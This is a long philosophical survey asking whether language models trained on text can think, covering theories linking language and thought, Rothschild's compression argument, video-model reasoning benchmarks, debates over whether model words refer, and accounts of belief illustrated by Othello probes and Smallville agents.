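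So natural language helps people think, sometimes a great deal, but digits, diagrams, plastic tokens and an imagined abacus can help in some of the same ways. On Clark's account, someone still has to understand the written steps, so his view doesn't imply that writing them out amounts to thinking, either in a person or in a language model that produces them before its answer.

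## What does each version imply for a system trained only on text?

Even if language is necessary for thought, it may not be sufficient, so a fluent language model meets at most one condition for thought. On some versions of the claim that thought requires language, it is unclear whether the model meets even that condition.

Davidson is a partial exception, because he thought that anything that speaks and interprets a language has beliefs. On his view, a model would have beliefs if it counted as a speaker, but that may require more than producing good sentences.

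The evidence about aphasia suggests that adults can reason without the brain's language network. It leaves open whether a system can learn to reason from language, so it doesn't show that language models can't think.

### What each version requires of a model

| Version | What a text-only model has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative view | A means of expressing thoughts | A conceptual faculty, built in or learned |
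| Language as source | More text than anyone could read | The ability to form concepts from it |
| Language as tool | Written steps that it can use later | An understanding of each step |
| Medium of conscious thought | Sentences that resemble inner speech | Consciousness, and sentences that do the work of thoughts |
| Medium that joins domains | Sentences that combine subjects | Separate systems whose results the sentences combine |
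| Conceptual necessity (Davidson) | Fluent sentences, including ones about mistakes | The ability to interpret speakers, and a grasp of objective truth |
| Conceptual necessity (Brandom) | Many correct inferences from sentence to sentence | Commitments that others can hold it to |

On Davidson's version, a model would have to understand that what it holds true may be false. Language models write sensibly about error and often withdraw a claim when a user objects, but they might do so only because people write such things at those points in a conversation. Triangulation is another obstacle, since it requires two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other. A text-only model receives its user's description of a tree but never encounters the tree. Whether its word "tree" can refer to trees anyway is a separate question.

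Brandom's parrot says "red" when it sees something red, but it can't infer anything from that. A text-only model, by contrast, reliably writes that scarlet things are red, though it has never responded to a red thing. However, Brandom also thinks that a speaker takes on commitments, and nobody holds a chatbot to what it told a different user.

The domain-joining version is easy to misapply to machines. A model can produce sentences that combine information from different domains, but the woman looking for the toy also has two faculties whose results her sentence joins. A model that reads "the toy is to the left of the blue wall" gets a thought that somebody else has put together. Training might give the model separate internal systems for space and colour, whose results its own sentences combine, or it might only teach the model which combinations people tend to write. Even if a model had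 nothing to join, that wouldn't show that it can't think, because Carruthers's claim is only about human minds.

On the communicative view, a text-only model has learned from the messages people send each other, and it needs something besides language to think with. Its designers could connect it to a separate reasoning system. It might also develop a conceptual faculty in training, because a system that keeps track of where a toy is can better predict what people will write about it. Whether a model thinks therefore depends, on this view, more on its internal workings than on how well it talks.

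### Rothschild's argument

In *Language and Thought* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in the other direction, from language models to the role of language in thinking. He treats the development of AI as a vast experiment in cognitive science, and focuses on the result that only systems with extensive training in language reason well across domains. A domain is a subject such as number, location or the behaviour of agents with goals. A system reasons across domains if it can draw good inferences about many of them and combine several in one inference.

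This result surprised many people. Carruthers wrote in 2002 that neural networks had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns, and that there were principled reasons to think they could not explain structured thinking.

To illustrate the success of language models, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the other three. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side, depending on slope and friction, and might fall off. The answer draws on knowledge of tables, toilet rolls and gravity. It is less impressive if one imagines the roll standing on its end, because the roll would then probably stay put, and the model didn't mention that possibility.

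Rothschild agrees that language alone doesn't guarantee such answers. He imagines a "fluent idiot" that always writes grammatical sentences on roughly the right topic. When someone asks why US states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. Real language models do much better, and he argues that they can't do so just by copying, since no collection of texts contains a ready answer to every question.

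He uses "reason" to mean only that a system produces reasonable conclusions, "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out". He sets aside whether it has the mental states that go with reasoning in people. Davidson's followers could therefore accept his result and still deny that any language model has beliefs.

He also claims that systems without language have stayed narrow. Neural networks recognise faces, drive cars and play Go, but each does little else. A system that learns a video game by playing it usually needs far more practice than a person, who already knows something about tools, obstacles and opponents.

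### The stolen bicycle

Rothschild thinks that language helps because it leaves so much out. Suppose someone steals his bicycle from outside his office. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, at eight bits per letter and ignoring spaces. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12,000,000 bits, more than 60,000 times as many. The video also shows details such as what the thief looked like and how the lock broke, but most of this information is irrelevant if all that matters is that the bicycle is gone.

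The extra detail makes prediction harder. A system that continues a text chooses from a limited number of words, most of them unlikely given the preceding words, while a system that continues a video chooses from vastly more possible frames. The video system also has to work out which features of the scene matter before it can infer anything useful from them. In a text, the writer has already picked out most of those features. Chess notation is also compact, but it can only describe chess. Natural language is compact and can describe almost anything, and he argues that this combination makes general inference feasible for a neural network.

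He considers the alternative explanation that language helps because it can express so many thoughts. He thinks this can't be the whole story, because a large neural network can already represent almost any pattern. Without language, it lacks a practical way to learn the right ones.

A more serious rival explanation is that texts contain a great deal of human reasoning. People write down arguments, explanations, plans and corrections far more often than they film themselves reasoning. A model might reason well because of what the texts contain, not because language is a compact medium. People who hold the communicative view would expect this. Rothschild himself notes that a language model can't learn a language without also learning a lot about the world. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give similar networks the same information in a different form, but existing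 systems differ in too many other ways to provide that comparison.

### What this could show about people

Rothschild suggests that if learning from language gives a neural network such wide abilities, learning a language might also transform a human mind. He accepts that people can do every kind of thinking tested so far without language, but proposes that language makes some inferences much easier. He doesn't claim that language is the only way to combine thoughts about different subjects.

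Rothschild also questions Pinker's argument that languages compress information because mouths are slow, while the parts of a brain can exchange information quickly and don't need to compress it. He replies that a brain could have another reason to compress information, because inference gets harder as irrelevant detail increases. If so, the efficiency that Fedorenko and colleagues find in languages might partly reflect how useful languages are for thinking.

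The differences between people and models limit the argument. Language models start with much less built-in structure than people do, and they learn from orders of magnitude more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime. People also learn from what they see and do. Infants and animals distinguish objects, agents and causes without words, so language probably reflects many of these distinctions rather than creating them. He considers it an open question how many of our abstractions come from language.

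He is more confident that models are evidence against Fodor's claim that nothing could learn to reason in a natural language without first having a language of thought. His argument does not establish this, because it is only about producing good conclusions, and Fodor was concerned with understanding. A network might also develop a language-like inner system while it learns, but Fodor thought a learner must start with such a system, and the network would not have.

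### Video models that seem to reason

Rothschild says that a video model trained without language would refute his claim about AI, for example, if its continuations of videos showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers.

Veo 3, a video generator from Google, looks like a candidate. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it pictures with written instructions, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one. Within ten attempts it solved 78% of five-by-five mazes, while Veo 2 solved 14%. It completed visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but did worse than chance when the object had to rotate.

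However, a language model rewrites users' instructions before Veo receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved some tasks itself, such as simple Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the rewriter is unlikely to explain Veo's success on those. But Veo also learned from video and audio clips that Gemini models had captioned, according to Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025). A later video model learned from text as well as captioned clips, according to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*. So neither system's performance can refute a claim about what AI can do without language.

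Such models also may not reason well. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested nine video generators on visual tasks that required both the right result and a legitimate way of reaching it. The best, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, and puzzles with explicit rules were the hardest overall. A video can look well reasoned even when its solution is wrong. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of the process but reached the right result only 1.6% of the time. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that answers can even become more accurate while the frames that supposedly lead to them stay inconsistent.

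Wiedemer and colleagues compared the successive frames of a video to the written steps of a language model. But these video generators work on the whole clip at once, removing noise from it step by step, and *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that the apparent reasoning takes place mainly over these denoising steps, not from frame to frame. A study by He and colleagues found that the later denoising steps mostly refine an early guess and seldom correct it.

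Chain reactions are a more direct test of causal reasoning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, gave nine openly available generators the first frame of simulated scenes in which one collision leads to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generated motion scored 0.194 for matching the simulation in location alone, but only 0.043 when the timing also had to match. The models recovered more of the right events when the instructions described the whole chain, but the motion was still poor. They also responded badly to changes in the scene, such as a missing or heavier object. A good causal reasoner would change everything that depended on that object and nothing else.

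### Learning from video without words

Some systems do learn from video without descriptions. In *VideoWorld*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on unlabelled videos, and it learned to play Go at the level of a fifth-rank professional. But Go has a small board and a limited number of moves, and Rothschild expects neural networks to succeed without language in settings like this.

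*VideoWorld 2* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's next system, which learned to fold paper from videos of people doing it. The system uses a ready-made video generator to handle appearances. Such generators often learn from captioned clips, so language may have influenced the system indirectly. But this generator had never learned the tasks and could not do them on its own.

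The best evidence against part of Rothschild's claim comes from V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested it much as psychologists test infants in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. Psychologists measure how long an infant looks at each event, but here the researchers measured how far the model's predictions were from what happened. On one set of videos, its error was greater for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. Two multimodal language models, which take video as well as text, did little better than chance, as did a model that predicted pixels. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video did better than chance.

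Rothschild had written that no network learns intuitive physics from videos alone, which this result contradicts. It does not refute his wider claim, because V-JEPA showed no reasoning about numbers or people's goals. The model averaged only 66% and 62% on two other sets of videos, and it did not reliably detect impossible collisions.

V-JEPA also bears on his explanation. Unlike the model that predicted pixels, it predicts a simplified representation of the video, which it learns for itself and which omits unpredictable detail. Its success supports the idea that abstraction makes prediction easier, but also shows that a network can find some useful abstractions without getting them from language.

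### Learning a new game

Another of Rothschild's tests is whether a game-playing system can learn new video games as quickly as people do. In 2025 he wrote that no AI system could, however much training it had. An AI system can now do this for at least one kind of game.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level when it ran with the second software at its highest level of effort.

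These games require a player to explore, form a theory and plan, but they have fixed rules and clear endings, so success at them doesn't show that Astra could learn any video game that people play. Rothschild's thesis is about systems without language, and Astra learned from a great deal of language, so he would expect it to succeed. But he doesn't mention language when he states his condition, so a strict reader might say that Astra has come close to meeting it. The best openly available entry by the end of June was also a language model, a small one that played by writing and running programs (ARC Prize, 2026).

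Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record the order in which it planned to adjust parts of a mechanism. The shorthand left out nearly everything except what mattered for the next moves, which fits the idea that compression helps with inference. It was closer to chess notation than to English, so a system that has learned from natural language may do some of its reasoning in a medium that suits the problem better, as people do with digits and diagrams.

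### Which systems have learned only from text?

None of these results shows what text alone can do. The answer about the toilet roll came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on images and sound as well as text. Astra can use a computer and, according to OpenAI, helps solve problems that appear on the screen. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, can also involve tools. When a model writes and runs a program, it gets back a result that no person wrote.

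Text-only models still exist, mainly among those that anyone can download. GPT-3, from 2020, learned only from text, as did the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The gpt-oss models are a less simple case than GPT-3 because their training included reinforcement learning and tool use, although all their input was text.

These additions could supply some of what the different versions require. A model that receives a photograph of the tree its user is describing has at least some of the contact with a shared object that Davidson's triangulation requires. Training on images might give a model separate knowledge of shapes and colours for its sentences to join. A program that fails to run can show that an answer was wrong even if nobody says so. If a leading model satisfies one of these conditions, researchers will still need to test a text-only model to find out whether text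 is enough.

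## Can words learned only from text refer to things?

A thought that can be true or false has to be about something. "Peano was Italian" is true because of facts about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If a system's word "Peano" referred to nobody, the system would say nothing true or false by writing that sentence. So if a text-only model's words refer to nothing, it has no propositional thoughts in those words, however well it seems to reason. Reference doesn't guarantee thought, though, since the name "Shakespeare" in a biography refers to the poet even though the book doesn't think.

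*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about these models to older disagreements about language and cognition. Philosophers had long disagreed, for example, about how much a speaker must know about a thing, or how closely they must be connected to it, to refer to it.

### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define form as whatever one can observe of language, such as ink marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what people use it to communicate. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind, which is not part of the language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form can't learn this relation because its training data contain only the expressions.

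Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and in time can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to say. They argue that even its earlier replies made sense only because A read a meaning into them.

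Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Text-only models now give sensible advice in such cases, so the story is no longer a good guide to what a system trained on text will write. Bender and Koller also thought that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, but a model that generalises doesn't have to do that. Their main point would still apply to a better octopus. If it had read a great deal about coconuts, it might be able to explain how to build the catapult but still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

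In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and is then asked to run one. They say that it couldn't, because it has never observed what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which list inputs together with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. This is possible because a program's inputs and outputs can themselves be text. The argument is therefore strongest for words such as "dog", which refer to things that text can't contain.

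*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) gives a more formal version of the argument. In it, two groups of speakers live in such different worlds that they have no concepts in common, but they use the same words in the same statistical patterns. A language model learns only the words and the patterns, so what it has learned doesn't determine which group's concepts the words stand for. The speakers don't have this problem, because they learned their concepts along with their words.

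### Inheriting a reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the texts a model learns from are more than bare form, because they have a history. They rely on externalism, the view of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings, not only on what the speaker knows. Suppose some ants crawling through sand happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke sends a friend the same sentence. Luke has read one short article about Peano, which made the same claim. The article was wrong, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

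The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is actually true of Gödel. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to Peano. A model that learned from the same article would have the name through the same chain of people. Luke lacks experience and knowledge of Peano too, so lacking them can't be what prevents the model's word from referring.

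The argument about two worlds has the same problem. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, nothing people on either planet believed about "water" distinguished the two liquids, yet each group's word referred to the liquid around them. Likewise, the words of a model that learned from our texts could refer to things in our world, even if nothing inside the model ruled out the other world.

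Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model can refer to something by name depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. Even a speaker who knows nothing about the thing she names needs this intention. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains that David Kaplan denied that two marks are the same word just because they look alike. On his view, a system without the right intentions might not be producing the word "Peano" at all, although the paper itself argues that chatbots' output is meaningful.

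Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the intention Kripke requires can't be very demanding, because small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even an undemanding intention. But training may substitute for it. Kripke's condition excludes a man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" because he changes how the name is used, whereas training pushes a model towards using the name as its texts do. Anyone who thinks only an intention can connect one use of a name to the next will not accept this substitute.

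### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a machine can pass on a reference without intending anything. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative reference and think new sentences can have derivative meaning too. A program that swaps names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. A program that picks words at random might produce the same sentence by luck. Each word would still refer or mean something, but the sentence as a whole would have no meaning. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are more like the first program, because the models reliably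 produce intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

On this account, a model could be a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library, and have no beliefs or intentions. Invented names are a problem for this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no earlier text had used it for him, so the name can't have inherited that reference. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts, so even the things named are new.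 Lederman and Mahowald don't test how reliably models can do this, and only ask what would follow if they can.

Perhaps the reference comes from some person's intentions at another point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who give feedback during training might supply it, but models without such feedback could probably do the task too.
- The model's makers might have intended its words to refer, as the makers of a thermometer intend its numbers to stand for temperatures. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.
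- The user who wrote the prompt might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the same prompt could have come from a random generator.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but readers can also understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a version of the second option. It holds that the names a model uses do not belong to human chains of communication, but that the intentions behind the model's design can still make its output true or false.

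A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would also predict how the model answers further questions about her. For an interpretationist, its success is direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have such attitudes.

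Much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day, and this weakens the example. If the model meant Robespierre, something must make it him and not Saint-Just. A user could test this by returning to the same point in the conversation many times and asking for the answer. If the model sometimes named Robespierre and sometimes Saint-Just, it would be hard to argue that it had meant either. The typed picture doesn't have this problem, because what the model names is in the conversation.

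### Triangulation without a shared tree

Davidson thought that speakers must respond to the same objects as well as to each other, so that the two speakers and the object form a triangle. Suppose a user looks at an oak and types "the oak has lost its leaves". She responds to the tree, and the model responds to her sentence. If she had typed the same thing with no tree in sight, the model would have replied in the same way. The triangle is missing a side, because the model is connected to the tree only through the user.

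This is a problem for both uses of triangulation that Ludwig distinguishes in Davidson's work. The model has no response to the oak that is independent of the user's, so a common cause can't settle what the two are talking about. It also has no view of this oak to compare with hers.

A language model does have other sources of information about oaks. If the user writes that the oak has lost its needles, the model can object that oaks have leaves, because many people have written about them. Two historians who argue about Peano rely on other people's words in the same way. Davidson could answer that the historians learned their first words from people who were looking at the same things as they were. Bender and Koller cite evidence that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen.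 This shows how children learn, but other kinds of speakers may not have to learn that way.

Human feedback may bring a model closer to Davidson's picture. Lederman and Mahowald report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think current models can refer mainly because of human feedback, since the people who judge a model's answers hold its words to a standard of truth. These judges resemble Davidson's teacher, who rewards a child for saying "table" at the right moment. But the model has never seen a table, while the child can see the same one the teacher sees.

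Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that suggests shared perception isn't necessary for reference. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that his words refer. However, Izzy has a body and is inside the place he wants to leave, so he has some contact with what "here" refers to. The intuition may depend partly on that.

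Text is one kind of object that a text-only model shares with its user. When a user sends a picture of a house drawn in typed characters, both have the same picture. If the model writes that the roof has five strokes and the user counts four, they can check the picture. So a text-only model may meet the causal part of Davidson's condition for "comma", "sonnet" and "the second line", even if it doesn't for "oak". Davidson also required both speakers to be aware that they share a world, and a common text doesn't guarantee that awareness.

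Failing his test would not prove that a model's words don't refer, because Ludwig's objection about television viewers suggests that a common cause doesn't single out one object for people either. Other work on language models draws on different parts of Davidson's philosophy. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson uses Davidson's criticism of conceptual schemes to argue that models don't create worlds of their own, detached from what people share. In *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, Koťátko (2025) asks how far Davidson's theory of meaning can describe how models handle linguistic tricks and shifts between types of discourse.

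### Is it enough to make the right inferences?

According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), externalism explains how a model's words may be connected to earlier human uses but leaves too much else undescribed. A word's meaning may also depend partly on its relations to other words, and models learn a lot about those relations. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that meanings consist of relations between concepts, and that a model can therefore use words meaningfully without perceiving what they refer to.

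Inferentialists such as Brandom explain meaning through inference. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) draws on his distinction between three forms of the view. Weak inferentialism holds that inferential connections are necessary for having a concept. Strong inferentialism, which Brandom accepts, holds that they are sufficient, but includes among them the circumstances in which people apply a word and what they do as a result, such as seeing a red light and stopping. Hyper-inferentialism holds that inferences from one sentence to another are enough. A text-only model makes only inferences of that kind, so inference alone would give its words meaning only if hyper-inferentialism were true. The paper suggests that models which also take images could fit the strong form.

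Twin Earth is a problem for hyper-inferentialism. People on the two planets make the same inferences with the word "water" but refer to different liquids, so inference alone can't determine what the word refers to. Something else, such as the word's history, must contribute. Brandom can include history because he explains reference partly through anaphora, the relation by which "he" gets its reference from an earlier use of "Peano". If later uses of a name get their reference from earlier ones in the same way, his account also includes a chain of use, and a language model's words could be part of that chain.

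He also requires speakers to take responsibility for what they say. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues on this basis that a language model contributes to communication without taking part in the exchange of reasons. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) gives an example of such an exchange. Someone says "There is a tiger" after seeing Tibby, a large tabby cat. When asked why she said it, she can explain that she mistook Tibby for a tiger. A text-only model can't truthfully give that reason, but it could answer that it relied on the user's description, much as Luke relied on his article. The user can hold it to that answer for the rest of the conversation, so the difference between a model and a human speaker may be partly a matter of degree.

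### What text conveys about a flower

Luke can refer to Peano, but he knows so little about him that he could have few thoughts about him. A model's thoughts about flowers would likewise depend on how much it had learned about them from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with two existing sets of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven of the scales were for qualities such as how good or bad, how exciting and how concrete what the word refers to is, and were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were for how much people experience it through a particular sense, such as smell or touch, and five were for how much they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body, such as the hands.

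GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. On most of the non-sensory scales, the models' average ratings had a correlation above 0.5 with people's. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.90 on the scale for how good or bad a thing is. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

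| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The text-only models did not match people on any scale for the senses or movement. This might be because people seldom write about which part of the body they use, or because such knowledge requires a body. The models at first replied that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing. Since the questions were about people, the models could in principle have learned the answers from text.

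GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini over PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model can reach that level without training on images.

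A newer study suggests that the results depend heavily on how models are questioned. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that each one brought to mind. They sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. For each noun, they compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

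In that experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, but a second experiment, with 236 abstract words from an English study, gave similar figures of 0.33 and 0.91. These comparisons put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the human figures are for averages over many people, and a single person would also score lower.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best correlation with people's ratings rose to 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. So the models had learned much of what people associate with these words, but did not use it in the same way when they listed properties freely. Several of the models had been trained on images and still showed this difference. Two people can associate very different things with justice and still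 disagree about whether a particular verdict was just, so the difference does not show that a model's word "justice" fails to refer to justice.

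## Do language models have states that work as beliefs?

Even if a language model's words refer to things, the model might have no more beliefs than a biography does. To have propositional thoughts, it would need states that play the role that beliefs play in people, and philosophers disagree about what that role is.

### Three accounts of belief

Suppose a woman believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. On the representational account, held by Fodor and probably the most common among philosophers of mind, she has an inner representation with that content, which she reasons from and acts on. On the dispositional account, her inner workings matter much less. In Robert Stalnaker's version, she believes a claim if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if that claim and her other beliefs were true. According to interpretationism, the view of Davidson and Dennett,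 she has whatever beliefs best make sense of what she says and does.

These accounts require different evidence about a model. A dispositionalist looks at how it answers across many prompts and whether it acts on its answers, for instance when it plans a trip. An interpretationist looks at the same behaviour but asks whether beliefs and desires explain it better than any alternative. Anyone who holds the representational account has to look inside the model. This is much easier with models than with people, because researchers can read and change any number in the network and rerun it from the same starting point.

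Behaviour is harder to use. An experimenter can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that nobody can pay a model, and that it's unclear a model would care about the money. A model will also say that the tower is in Rome if a user asks it to play someone who thinks so. People can play parts too, but afterwards they go back to acting on what they really think. A chatbot that only answers questions does little else that an observer could compare with the performance.

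In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether chatbots have beliefs and desires in the full sense. They think the way models play games suggests that models can pursue plans, but they don't find the evidence decisive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue more directly that models have beliefs because they can answer questions and make suggestions. But these abilities don't seem to be enough to show belief. Davidson's missile behaved as if it wanted to destroy a plane, but a better explanation of its flight removed the reason to say that it did.

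Many of a model's answers also change with the wording of the question. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests that if a model gives the same answer however it is asked, it probably has a belief, true or false. He compares cases where the answer depends on the prompt to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", when a person has no definite belief either way. Schwitzgebel also thinks that having a belief partly involves being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so on his view a model without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

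### Agents that keep their beliefs in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the case is stronger for language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a program that prompts the model to observe, plan and act. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. Its observations go into a text file, the memory stream, as English sentences. A language model, GPT-3.5, rates the memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The conclusions and plans also go into the file.

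One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes that p if its memory stream contains a sentence with the content p, and desires that p if the stream contains the sentence "You desire that p". They argue that these sentences give the agent the dispositions of a believer, so it counts as a believer on any dispositional account that doesn't require consciousness. It should also count as one on interpretationism, because little would connect its many conversations if it didn't have the goal of holding a party.

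The sentences in the file resemble the contents of Fodor's belief box, except that they are in English. If someone deleted the sentence about the party, the invitations would presumably stop. But Carruthers's question about inner speech applies here too, namely whether the sentence itself causes the behavior or only conveys its content to something that does. The file has no effect until the language model turns its sentences into patterns of activity and produces a plan from them. A sentence in the file may therefore be more like a diary entry than a belief.

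The file also contains very little of what the agent would need to believe. It may record that there will be a party, but probably not that guests need to know when to come. According to Davidson's holism, nothing could count as a belief about a party without many background beliefs of this kind. If the agent has them, they are in the language model, so the case for language agents depends on whether the model itself has anything that works as a belief.

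### A board the model never saw

The clearest evidence of such states comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". Nothing in the training described the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

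This doesn't show that the model uses a representation of the board. Its activity might preserve only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from that. So the researchers altered the activity until a probe indicated, for example, a white disc where there had been a black one. The model then predicted moves that suited the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

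Goldstein and Levinstein argue from results like this that language models meet the conditions that several theories set for mental representation. The models' internal states carry information, affect what the models write and support some sensible reasoning. Their structure can also match what they represent. For example, models trained only on text arrange colour words somewhat as people arrange colours by similarity. The states also arose through selection, because training keeps changes that improve prediction, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive and reproduce. Many of Davidson's critics hold that an animal's history can make one of its inner states a mistake. If they are right, a model's training might do the same.

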